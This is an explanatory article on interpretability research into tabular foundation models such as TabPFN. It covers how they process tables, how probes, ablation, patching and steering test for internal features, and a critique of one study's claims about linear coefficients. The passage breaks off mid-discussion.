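# Interpretable internal features in tabular foundation models: what the experiments show

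## How tabular foundation models work and what an internal feature would be

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that predicts missing labels in a new table without changing its weights. Its developers train it once on a very large number of other tables. A user then supplies a table in which most rows have a known label, and the network predicts the remaining labels in a single pass. The labelled rows are the context, and the rows with missing labels are query rows. Learning a task from examples at prediction time is called in-context learning. Older methods such as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, must be trained again for each new table.

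The best-known family of tabular foundation models is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced its second version, TabPFN v2, which is now a common subject for studies of how these networks work internally. Since late 2025, a few groups have reported recognisable quantities inside these networks, including the slope of a line, the product of two columns, a medical concept and a causal parent. What these reports mean depends on how the network moves information around, which a small example can illustrate.

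### One table through TabPFN v2

Take four flats with known rents and a fifth without one.

| Area (m²) | Age (years) | Distance to station (km) | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.0 | 900 |
| 65 | 30 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 80 | 5 | 3.0 | 1,300 |
| 55 | 60 | 2.0 | 850 |
| 70 | 20 | 1.5 | ? |

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes how the model turns a table into vectors. Pre-processing turns categories into numbers and normalises the columns. The model then converts each cell into a vector and adds a small perturbation to mark which column it came from. Each row's label also gets a vector. The query row has no rent, so a dummy value stands in for it. The vector at that position is the answer token, from which the model later reads its prediction. With N context rows, d columns and vectors of length k, the input is an array of (N+1) × (d+1) × k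 numbers. TabPFN v2 uses vectors of length 192, so this table becomes 5 × 4 × 192 = 3,840 numbers. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the released model groups columns in pairs, so three columns would fill two vectors per row rather than three.

The array passes through 12 layers, each containing two kinds of attention and a small feed-forward network. To update a vector, attention computes a weight for every vector in some set, takes the weighted average of their transformed contents, and adds the result to the original vector. Sample attention mixes information between rows, so the vector for the fifth flat's area draws on the areas of the other four. Feature attention mixes information between the columns of one row, so the fifth flat's answer token can draw on its own area, age and distance. Query rows draw only on context rows and never on each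 other, as Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*.

Predicting a sensible rent takes both kinds of attention. Feature attention can carry "70 m²" into the answer token and "40 m²" into the label vector that already holds the first flat's rent of 900. Sample attention can then compare the answer token with the four label vectors and give the most weight to the flats that resemble the fifth. After the last layer, a decoder maps the answer token to a rent, or to scores for up to ten classes for classification. This is one computation the architecture allows, but it takes experiments to find out what the trained network does. Those experiments work on its hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next.

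These experiments are hard to compare because papers describe the models' layers inconsistently. Gupta and colleagues put sample attention first within each layer, while *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations*, a chemistry paper using TabPFN, gives the opposite order. The chemistry paper also uses "row-wise" for attention within a row, whereas Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, use it for attention across rows. Layer numbering is even less consistent. Biloš and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 9 is the tenth of twelve and would be layer 10 in a paper that counts from one. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, also count from zero in the newer TabPFN-3, but their layer 0 comes after six earlier blocks that they don't count.

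### Pre-training on invented tables

TabPFN is a prior-fitted network, a class of model that Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022. The designers write a program that generates random prediction tasks; the distribution of these tasks is the prior. To train the network, they repeatedly draw a table from the prior, hide the labels of some rows, have the network predict them, and adjust the weights so that it assigns the true labels higher probability. *Better Than Trees for Tabular Data* puts the number of generated datasets used to train TabPFN v2 at 100 million.

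Most of the tables come from structural causal models. In such a model, variables are joined by arrows, and each variable is a function of the variables that point to it. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent generator. It samples the size of the table, the mix of numerical and categorical columns, and the type of label. It also samples a graph without cycles and passes random vectors along the arrows. Each node applies a random function from one of eight families, some smooth and some not. Some nodes become columns, another becomes the label, and the rest stay hidden. Finally, the generator discards tables whose label cannot be learned from the columns. In the flats example, a hidden node might be the wealth of the neighbourhood, which affects both rent and distance to a station.

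The quantity that the network comes to approximate has an exact form. In the notation of *From keypoints to classifications*, an application of TabPFN to posture screening, it is

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here D is the context, x the query row without its label, y the label, and φ a mechanism that could have generated the data. The factor p(φ) is how often the generator produces that mechanism, p(D | φ) is how well the mechanism accounts for the labelled rows, and p(y | x, φ) is the probability of the query row's label under that mechanism. The integral averages over all mechanisms to give the posterior predictive distribution. The network never evaluates this integral. Its training loss is −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability it gave to the true label. The average of this loss over the generated tables is lowest when q equals the posterior predictive distribution,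 so training on prediction errors alone pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer.

The loss does not require the network to represent φ, so a search for slopes or causes inside it may find none. To predict a flat's rent, one network might estimate the slope of rent against area and multiply it by the flat's area, while another might average the rents of similar flats. If their predictions agree, they have the same loss whichever method they use.

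The answer is also Bayesian only relative to the invented prior, and the choice of prior has large effects. Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes, a classical method that states its prior over functions explicitly. On the Griewank function, a standard test, with ten inputs, 400 rows and little noise, the relative error was 0.100 for TabPFN and 0.007 for the Gaussian process. On another test function, Rosenbrock, TabPFN did better, with an error of 0.105 against 0.337. Cheng and colleagues changed only the generator of training tables for an existing architecture and report a gain of 228 Elo points on regression tables. Elo is a rating computed from head-to-head results, on a scale that puts a default random forest at 1,000. The developers made this measurement themselves, but it suggests that a good part of such a network's ability comes from its training tables.

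### Other designs, and which models lead now

TabPFN-2.5 keeps the layout of version 2 and groups columns in threes. According to Gong and colleagues, its classifier has 24 layers and still uses vectors of length 192. The regression model is a separate network with about 10 million weights, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN.

Mitra also gives each cell its own vector, but it has no positional encoding, so nothing in a vector marks which column or row it came from. Reordering the columns therefore leaves its prediction exactly unchanged. Biloš and colleagues also list Mitra's separate slot for the label as a difference from TabPFN v2, but Gupta and colleagues describe a separate label vector in TabPFN v2 too. The clearer difference is that Mitra lacks column marks, though this may matter little in practice, since TabPFN v2's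 benchmark accuracy did not change when Biloš and colleagues set its column-specific weights to zero.

Alternating attention over every cell takes too much compute on large tables, so *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compresses each row first. Three layers process the columns, and three more combine the cells of each row into a single vector of length 512. Another 12 layers then exchange information only between rows. In those later layers the fifth flat is one vector, with no separate place for its area or its rent, so a researcher cannot ask which column's vector holds a quantity. TabICLv2 keeps this design but mixes the context labels into the cells before compression. TabPFN-3 also switched to compressing rows first, with 24 layers after the compression.

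Cheng and colleagues reproduce the October 2026 standings on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets on which 99 methods compete.

| Model | Rank | Elo | Internal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1 | 1,957 | none known |
| LimiX-2 | 2 | 1,948 | none known |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4 | 1,859 | none known |
| Mitra-v2 | 9 | 1,761 | none known |
| TabPFN-3 | 12 | 1,626 | Gong and colleagues |
| TabICLv2 | 16 | 1,561 | Biloš and colleagues; Gong and colleagues |

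The order of the top three entries in this table is uncertain because their error bars overlap. A month earlier, Prior Labs had claimed first place among 89 methods for a slower variant of TabPFN-3.5 that uses more computation for each prediction. The right-hand column matters more for interpretability. TabPFN-3 appears to be the newest model whose internals anyone has examined in print. Gong and colleagues study the geometry of its layers and the timing of its predictions, but do not search for slopes or concepts. Gupta and colleagues made their claims about coefficients for TabPFN v2, whose classifier has about 7 million weights, compared with 220 million in TabPFN-3.5. It is unknown whether anything found in the smaller network also holds in the larger one.

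### What would count as a feature

In research on language models, a feature is usually a direction in the hidden states that represents something recognisable, such as a place or a tone of voice. This idea relies on words meaning roughly the same thing from one text to the next and on the model storing facts about them, and tabular models have no equivalent of either. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) gives the example of the link between "Paris" and "France", which a language model can supply even if the prompt does not contain it. A network trained only on invented tables has no such facts to store. The third column might hold distance to a station in one table and blood sugar in another, and the same weights process both.

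The weights alone don't determine the function that turns columns into a label. The prediction is f(x; D, θ), where D is the context and θ is the weights. If four patients replace the four flats in D, θ stays the same but the relation between x and the prediction changes completely. The natural unit of study is therefore the fit, meaning the model together with one particular context, even though no weights change. A direction that tracks the effect of floor area in one fit could track something else, or nothing, in another.

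Pre-processing can change the quantity a researcher needs to look for in the hidden states. Suppose rent rises by 3 for each unit of some column, and pre-processing rescales that column from a standard deviation of 2 to a standard deviation of 1. The network then works with a slope of 6, so a search for a 3 may fail even if the network represents the slope. These models also normally average several passes, eight by default in TabPFN-3, and a hidden state belongs to just one of them. Balef and colleagues switched the averaging off for their study.

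Papers in this field often write that a model "encodes" a quantity, and the word covers three separate claims.

The weakest is that the quantity is decodable. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict the quantity from hidden states, does well on data held back from its training. (A good score can have dull causes, and controls exist to catch them.)

A stronger claim is that the model codes the quantity the same way across fits, so that a probe trained on hidden states from some contexts also works on new ones. Gupta and colleagues could read coefficients from hidden states within a single fit but got poor results when they pooled many fits, and they concluded that each fit codes coefficients differently. For the single-fit test, they had to build a table whose coefficients change from row to row, because in an ordinary table the coefficients are the same for every row and a probe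 has no variation to learn from.

The last claim is that the model uses the quantity. If part of a hidden state represents a slope of 3, and a researcher edits it to represent a slope of 4, the prediction should shift to match. Only an intervention can show this, because a network may carry information that its later layers don't use.

One of these claims can be true of a network while another is false. When Biloš and colleagues zeroed the output of the last column-processing block in TabICLv2, the model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. A probe trained on the intact network's row vectors predicted the class with an accuracy of 0.812 on that network, but only 0.555 on the damaged one. A new probe trained on the damaged vectors reached 0.752. Most of the class information was therefore still decodable, but in a form that neither the old probe nor the rest of the network could use properly.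 Conversely, a model might rely on a slope for every prediction but encode it differently in each context, so no single probe would find it across fits.

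## How to tell real structure from a probe artefact

Most claims about what a tabular foundation model represents begin with a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a hidden state by taking a weighted sum. Let h be a hidden state made up of p numbers, and let y be the quantity of interest, such as the slope of rent against floor area. The probe's prediction is

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₚhₚ + b

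Ordinary regression chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the squared error over rows for which the researcher knows y. The network's own weights stay fixed. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts ȳ scores 0. The score can be negative on rows that played no part in fitting the probe, because its predictions there can be worse than the mean.

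A high probe score, such as an R² of 0.9 for the slope, can be a probe artefact, meaning that it does not come from structure the network learned to represent. Artefacts have several causes, and a control that detects one can miss the others.

### Overfitting and memorised groups

If each column has its own vector, a row of the flats table has four vectors of 192 numbers at each layer, or 768 numbers. Gupta and colleagues join a row's vectors into one long list before fitting a probe. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe with 768 inputs to 1,000 rows in which every number, including the target, is random noise. Each extra weight lets the regression match a little more of the noise, and the expected R² on those rows is 768/999, or about 0.77. On new rows, the probe does much worse than always predicting the target's mean. With Gaussian noise, its expected squared error is over four times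 the variance of the target, an R² of about −3.3. With this many dimensions, only a score on held-out rows is worth reporting.

Holding out random rows is not enough when the target takes only a few distinct values. For example, a table might cover 20 cities, with 50 flats in each and a different slope of rent against area in every city. A random split puts flats from every city into both the training and the test rows. If the hidden states differ by city, the probe can score well by recognising each flat's city and returning the slope it learned for that city in training. Even a linear probe can do this if the 20 cities' average hidden states are linearly independent and each city's flats lie close to their average. For any 20 slopes, some linear map then assigns each city its slope. Holding out whole cities avoids the problem because the test slopes are new to the probe.

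Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a control for this kind of memorisation in language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second was much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on real tags (97.2%) but lowered its control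 accuracy to 80.6%. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

For the 20 cities, the equivalent control is to replace each city's slope with a random number, shared by all flats in that city, and refit the probe. Shuffling the slopes among individual flats is a much weaker control. Flats in the same city then no longer share a slope, so every probe fails on held-out rows, including one that relied on identifying the city.

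Two papers criticise control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for being good at memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control was misleading. A probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states cannot contain information about random labels. This assumption fails because a hidden state may identify the word, and the word determines the label.

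This objection matters less for the cities. A probe might get a high score on random numbers because it is powerful or because the hidden states identify the city. Either way, a high score on the real slopes is no longer evidence that the network represents slopes.

### Information that was already in the table

With its weights fixed, a network computes its hidden states from the table alone, so they cannot contain more information about a quantity than the table does. Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information between a quantity T and a hidden state R is

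I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The data-processing inequality states that I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X) whenever R is a function of the input X.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a language model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would then score the same on the first layer, the last layer and the raw text, so its score would describe the language rather than the network. In their experiments with deep, carefully tuned probes, the language model BERT gave more information about parts of speech than simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but admit they have no rigorous measure of ease.

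In a tabular model, X has to mean the whole table. A query row's own cells usually contain nothing about the slope of rent against area, which appears only in the labelled rows. If a probe can read the slope from a query row's hidden state, sample attention must have carried information from the labelled rows, but that information could be a few copied rents rather than an estimate of the slope.

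A researcher probing for the product of two columns needs a raw-input baseline, which is the same probe fitted to the original cells, because both factors are already in the row. If two columns a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the linear formula a/2 + b/2 − 1/4 explains six sevenths of the variance of ab, so the baseline can reach an R² of 0.86 without any multiplication. If the columns are independent but symmetric around zero, the best linear formula explains none of the variance. An R² of 0.9 from the model's activations would therefore be only slightly above the linear baseline in the first case, but far above it in the second.

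A linear probe on a network's activations can outperform one on the raw input even if the network has learned nothing. A layer with random weights computes many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and with enough of them a linear probe can often approximate a product of those inputs. In a transformer, random attention also mixes information between rows. An untrained baseline controls for this by applying the same probe to the same architecture with random weights.

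*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) shows how strong this baseline can be. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. A part-of-speech probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. About two thirds of the apparent gain from ELMo's first layer was therefore present without training that layer.

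Because such accuracies bunch together near the top, Voita and Titov also measure how much effort the probe needs. Imagine sending all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block and use it to compress the next one, where a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total cost is

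L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe fitted to the first i blocks. The total is low when a probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. On this measure the trained layer needed 192 kilobits and the random layer 294. Description length also settled a case that accuracy got backwards. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, and description length never did.

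A slope is continuous, so description-length probing of tabular models would need probes that output a probability density, and only differences between code lengths would be meaningful. Like any probe score, description length also does not show whether the network uses the probed quantity.

Researchers sometimes suggest adding hidden layers to a probe as an easier way to check how a network codes a quantity. If the deeper probe beats a linear one on held-out data, the network may code the quantity nonlinearly, or the probe may be computing the quantity itself. If the deeper probe does worse, it probably overfitted or was poorly trained, because it could in principle have imitated the linear probe. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that the network codes the quantity linearly.

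A probe may also build the target out of other quantities. If one linear probe can read u from a hidden state and another can read v, subtracting their weights gives a linear probe for u − v, whether or not the network ever computes the difference. This is a serious problem when probing for the product ab inside z = ab + c, because ab equals z − c, and both the answer z and the input c are probably decodable from the hidden states. If the target is only correlated with other decodable quantities, the researcher can regress it on them and probe for the residual, but this fails when the target is an exact linear combination of them, because the residual is zero. The researcher then has to check whether the target becomes decodable in an earlier layer than the answer, or intervene on the network.

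### Changing the network to see what it uses

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or neutralises a component and measures what the prediction loses. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average over many rows, or with its output on some other input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, define a necessity score as

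necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation) / (performance before)

If zeroing a component lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60, the score is 0.25, which is the drop divided by the original accuracy. The recommended check is to compare this score with the scores from zeroing random components of the same size, because zeros can push later layers into states that never occurred in training, which lowers accuracy whatever the component's role was.

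Ablation removes everything a component does, including work unrelated to the slope. A narrower test erases only the direction a probe has found. If w is the vector of the probe's weights, the edited hidden state is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Once the probe's direction is erased, the probe gives the same output for every row. Other directions may still carry the slope, so researchers often fit a new probe to the edited states, erase its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the slope. Each round risks removing something else that correlates with the slope, such as the predicted rent. Erasing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from the procedure itself.

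Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the network into another. Suppose that context A implies a rent of 15 per square metre and context B implies 20, and that the model predicts 1,250 for a flat of 70 m² in A and 1,600 in B. The researcher runs the model on A, replaces one hidden state with the corresponding one from B, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The restoration score is

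restoration = (patched prediction − prediction in A) / (prediction in B − prediction in A)

If the patched prediction is 1,530, the score is 280/350 = 0.8, so the copied state accounts for most of the difference between the two runs. Barez and colleagues warn that the score is unreliable when the two original predictions are close together. If B's prediction had been 1,255 rather than 1,600, a shift of 20 would produce a score of 4. Scores below 0 also occur.

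A high restoration score can be trivial because the decoder reads the prediction from the answer token alone. Copying that token's entire hidden state after the last layer therefore always gives a score of exactly 1. A test of the slope should copy only the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. Even then, the test can fail if the two fits both use a slope but encode it differently.

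Steering pushes the hidden state in a chosen direction v:

h̃ = h + αv

The direction added to the hidden state might be a probe's weight vector, or the average hidden state of high-slope tables minus that of low-slope tables, and α sets how strongly it is added. If the prediction moves, the direction has some causal influence. But Barez and colleagues caution that the intervention may affect several features at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Tabular data allow a stricter check, because the researcher knows how much the prediction should move. Raising the slope by 1 per square metre should widen the gap in predicted rent between a 40 m² flat and a 70 m² flat by 30. A direction that merely raises predicted rent would shift both flats by about the same amount.

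These tests can also miss a quantity that the network does use. Networks often have redundant pathways, so when a researcher removes the component that the network normally uses, another may compensate. Barez and colleagues therefore stress that unchanged performance after erasing a direction does not show that the network did not use the information. Ablating several suspected backups together can help, although the number of combinations grows quickly. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, similarly caution that later layers may repair or redistribute a change. They therefore weaken a signal by 10% instead of deleting it, then measure how much each slope in the model's predictions changes.

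### Causal abstraction and its critics

Patching one hidden state tests one variable, whereas causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a whole algorithm, such as "estimate the slope, multiply it by the area, add a constant". An alignment map links each variable in the algorithm to some part of the hidden states. The researcher then makes matching swaps in the algorithm and the network. For example, they replace table A's slope with table B's in the algorithm, and copy the part of the hidden state linked to the slope from the network's run on table B into its run on table A. If the two outputs agree over many pairs of tables, the algorithm counts as a higher-level description of what the network does.

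The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can align any neural network with any algorithm. Roughly, such a map can recover the input from the hidden state, run the algorithm itself, and pick a new hidden state that leads to the required output. Barez and colleagues note that this extends to networks with random weights. A perfect match under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

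Most studies avoid this by using only linear maps. The framework also allows nonlinear maps, and using only linear ones assumes that networks code their variables linearly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Powerful probes raise the same problem, and the precautions are similar. A researcher who uses a flexible map should also fit it to an untrained network, and should test it on tables that were not used to fit it.

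### Why tabular models suit these tests

In language research, people usually have to annotate the quantities that a probe looks for, but with tabular models the researcher can set them by writing the program that generates the table. Two tables can have the same value in every cell and differ only in the slope used to generate their labels, which makes them well suited to patching. The researcher can also choose distributions that weaken simpler explanations for a probe's success, such as columns centred on zero when the probe looks for a product, or hundreds of distinct slopes instead of 20.

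Sometimes the ideal answer is known as well. Zhao and colleagues generate linear tables with n rows and d uncorrelated columns, of which only k affect the label. If cⱼ is the ordinary least-squares slope for column j, the best estimate of the true slope is

λ × qⱼ × cⱼ, with λ = nv² / (nv² + kσ²)

where v² is the overall strength of the signal, σ² is the variance of the noise, and qⱼ is the probability, given the context, that column j matters at all. With 50 rows, ten columns that all matter, v² = 1 and σ = 1.5, every q is 1 and λ is 0.69, so an ideal predictor shrinks each least-squares slope by almost a third. This affects what a probe should look for. A model that predicts well from a noisy context has no access to the true slope, and a probe for the shrunken estimate may succeed where a probe for the true slope does poorly.

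The networks are also small. If each column has its own vector, the fifth flat's row has four vectors in each of TabPFN v2's 12 layers, so 48 patches cover every position in that row. It is also feasible to train new networks, which allows experiments that are impractical with large language models. Released tabular models differ in both architecture and training tables, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models of two designs on identical tables, with three random starts each. One design kept a separate vector for each column, and the other used one vector per row. The first came much closer to the ideal predictor when few columns mattered, but the difference almost vanished when all of them did. With ten columns, of which one mattered, errors in the slopes made up 98.4% of the gap. nanoTabPFN, a lightweight reimplementation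 of TabPFN meant for teaching, could be used for similar experiments. One useful experiment would be to train a copy on tables with no linear relations and check whether slopes can still be decoded from it.

Findings in a small copy may not carry over to a released model, so Zhao and colleagues repeated their intervention on TabPFN v2. They weakened the messages that feature attention carries from one pair of columns to the rest of the query row. In the last layer, the pair's slopes responded 2.3 times as strongly, relative to their least-squares values, when the pair contained the relevant column. This is evidence about which pathways control the slopes in the model's predictions, but it does not show that any hidden state represents a slope. Zhao and colleagues also say that their experiments do not establish where the network identifies the relevant columns.

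### A checklist for the experiments

- **Held-out data:** the score comes from new rows and, where the target has few distinct values, from new values of the target.
- **Memorisation:** the probe does much worse on random values that keep the same grouping as the real ones.
- **Baselines:** the probe beats the same probe on the raw table and on an untrained network, in accuracy or in the number of examples it needs.
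- **Derived quantities:** the probe could not have assembled the target from the inputs and the final prediction.
- **Transfer:** a probe fitted on some contexts works on others, if the claim is about the model and not a single fit.
- **Use:** editing the quantity moves the prediction by the expected amount for different query rows, and random edits of the same size do not.
- **Backups:** if an edit has no effect, the researcher has looked for other components that could compensate.
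- **Stability:** the result holds across random seeds and newly generated tables.

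## Can the coefficients of a linear function be read from TabPFN?

A statistician would predict a linear function by first estimating a coefficient for each column, so coefficients are an obvious thing to look for inside a tabular model. Gupta and colleagues searched for them in TabPFN v2 with tables generated by

z = αx + βy

where x and y are columns, z is the label, and α and β are the coefficients. If x were the area of a flat, α would be the extra rent per square metre. They tried two designs, which gave opposite results.

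### Separate tables and a switch column

In the separate-tables design, each pair of coefficients, α and β, had its own table and its own fit. Gupta and colleagues joined the hidden states of every row at one layer into one vector and trained a probe to predict α and β from it, so each table supplied one training example. The probe did poorly even on the tables used to train it, so they concluded that the coefficients are encoded differently in each fit.

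The switch design merged the tables into one. An extra column u, the switch, identified the coefficient pair behind each row:

z = α(u)x + β(u)y

TabPFN now needed only one fit. The probe predicted the coefficients of a single held-out row from that row's hidden states, without the vector for the switch. It did well on both training and test rows. Its R² rose sharply at layer 6 and fell at the last layer.

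Gupta and colleagues report these scores only as curves, with no R² values in the text. They also leave out the number of tables, rows and coefficient pairs, and the ranges of the variables. They don't say whether they regularised the probe or held out any coefficient pairs for testing. They include no untrained network, raw-table baseline or control task for comparison, so even very high scores would be hard to interpret.

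The paper's introduction presents the coefficients as quantities that the network represents explicitly, but after describing the experiment, they write that the successful probes probably rely on "dataset-specific signatures" and do not decode the coefficients themselves. The experiment's design supports this more cautious reading, because the two versions differ in much more than the number of fits.

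| | Separate tables | Switch column |
|---|---|---|
| One example for the probe | a whole table | one held-out row |
| Probe inputs, if a table has 100 rows | 57,600 | 576 |
| Number of fits | one per coefficient pair | one |
| Scaling of labels | separate for each pair | shared by all pairs |
| Column that identifies the pair | none | the switch |

Any of these differences could affect the probe's score. The explanations below are inferences from the design and from how TabPFN works, and Gupta and colleagues did not test them.

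### Why the probe may have failed on separate tables

For a table of 100 rows, with a 192-number vector for each of x, y and z in every row, the probe has 100 × 3 × 192 = 57,600 inputs. If there are fewer than 57,600 tables and their hidden states are linearly independent, an unregularised linear probe can fit any targets exactly, including random numbers. Poor training accuracy therefore suggests a problem with the probe, such as strong regularisation or an optimiser that stopped too early. It is not good evidence that the coefficients "no longer align" across fits, as the paper puts it.

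Failure on new tables would be easier to explain, and could happen even if TabPFN encoded coefficients the same way in every fit. The probe's input is a long list of hidden states in row order, so the weight it gives to the seventeenth row applies to a different random row in each table.

Pre-processing adds further differences. According to Prior Labs' documentation, all versions of TabPFN shuffle the columns by default and add an extra "fingerprint" column. If the shuffle varies between fits, the vector for x changes position in the probe's input. The marks that distinguish columns could matter too. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* found that TabPFN v2 can infer how columns relate even when their marks are random. The network might store a slope in a direction that depends on its column's mark, so new marks would change that direction. Fixing the random seed could prevent both problems, but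 the probing paper doesn't mention seeds.

When each table is fitted separately, a probe probably also can't recover the overall size of the coefficients. The reference page for Prior Labs' regressor lists the mean and standard deviation of the training labels among the values stored with each fit, which suggests that the network works with standardised labels. Suppose two tables have identical x and y columns but coefficients of (1, 2) and (3, 6). The labels in the second table are three times as large, but standardisation would remove that factor. The network would then receive identical input for both tables, so no probe could tell the two pairs of coefficients apart.

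This limits the score a probe can reach. If α and β are independent standard normal variables, and x and y are independent with equal variance, the standardised slope of x is about α/√(α² + β²). That slope explains π/4, or 79%, of the variance of α, so lost scale alone would not make a good probe fail badly.

A linear probe can also score poorly when the information is present. Biloš and colleagues tried to read the regression label from TabICLv2 with linear probes. The probes' R² was at most 0.07 at every layer and −0.469 at the last, while the model's own predictions reached 0.805. The model's nonlinear decoder could use information that the linear probes missed.

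It is therefore still unknown whether TabPFN encodes coefficients the same way across fits. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a 2026 workshop paper on TabPFN-2.5, reports that steering did not transfer across samples. This result is consistent with an encoding that depends on the context, but the experiment did not test coefficients directly.

### What the switch column gives away

The switch determines both coefficients exactly, so a probe that can identify the switch value can predict the coefficients without finding a slope. Removing the switch's vector from the probe's input does not prevent this, because feature attention can copy the switch value into the vectors for x, y and the answer token as early as the first layer.

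Because TabPFN v2 groups columns by default, the switch may have shared a vector with x or y. For *TabPFN-Wide* (2025), a version for tables with very many columns, the developers turned off grouping and other changes to the columns so that each vector would match one column. Gupta and colleagues do not mention doing the same.

Once the hidden states separate the switch values, a linear probe can return the coefficients it learned for each value, just as it could for the 20 cities. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a probe can easily recover a pair of numbers even from an untrained network. The experiment passed random pairs through fixed cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the pairs almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The probe's score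 did not distinguish this random network from a network of 1,024 units trained with strong weight decay, although the pairs explained only about 20% of the variance in the random network's features, compared with 99% in the trained network's.

Their random network received the coefficient pairs themselves in scrambled form. A switch value u only labels a pair, and neighbouring values can have very different coefficients. This makes the lookup harder, because if a vector simply contains a copy of u, a linear probe can read u but not an arbitrary function of it such as α(u). That may explain why the probe's score rose at layer 6 when the switch value was available much earlier. To predict well, TabPFN has to find context rows with the same switch value, which could push rows with different values into separate clusters by the middle layers and allow a lookup to start working. R² would also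 rise if layer 6 estimated the coefficients, so the timing fits both explanations. The fall at the last layer also fits both, since the decoder needs only the prediction.

The probe can also get information from the prediction, because its input includes the answer token. Suppose x and y are uniform between 0 and 1, and α and β are standard normal. A larger α tends to produce a larger z, so a linear probe that reads only z gets an R² of 0.375 for α. If x and y are centred on zero, that R² drops to 0. Even the best nonlinear formula using one row's x, y and z explains only half the variance of α, since one equation cannot determine two unknowns. An R² well above 0.5 would therefore mean that the probe used something besides that row's inputs and answer, though that something could still be the switch.

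Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test with hidden layers added to the probe. R² fell as they added layers, which they took as evidence that TabPFN encodes the coefficients linearly. Overfitting or poor optimisation is a more likely cause of the drop, and the same pattern would appear if both probes were looking up the switch.

### Coefficients in transformers trained on linear regression

An older experiment had more success with separate contexts. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers from scratch only on linear regression. Their main model had 16 layers and vectors of length 512, and each context contained 40 examples. On noiseless problems with eight inputs, its predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares.

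They then probed a model trained on problems with four inputs. One target was the moment vector XᵀY, which adds up each input multiplied by its label over all the examples. The other was the least-squares coefficients:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

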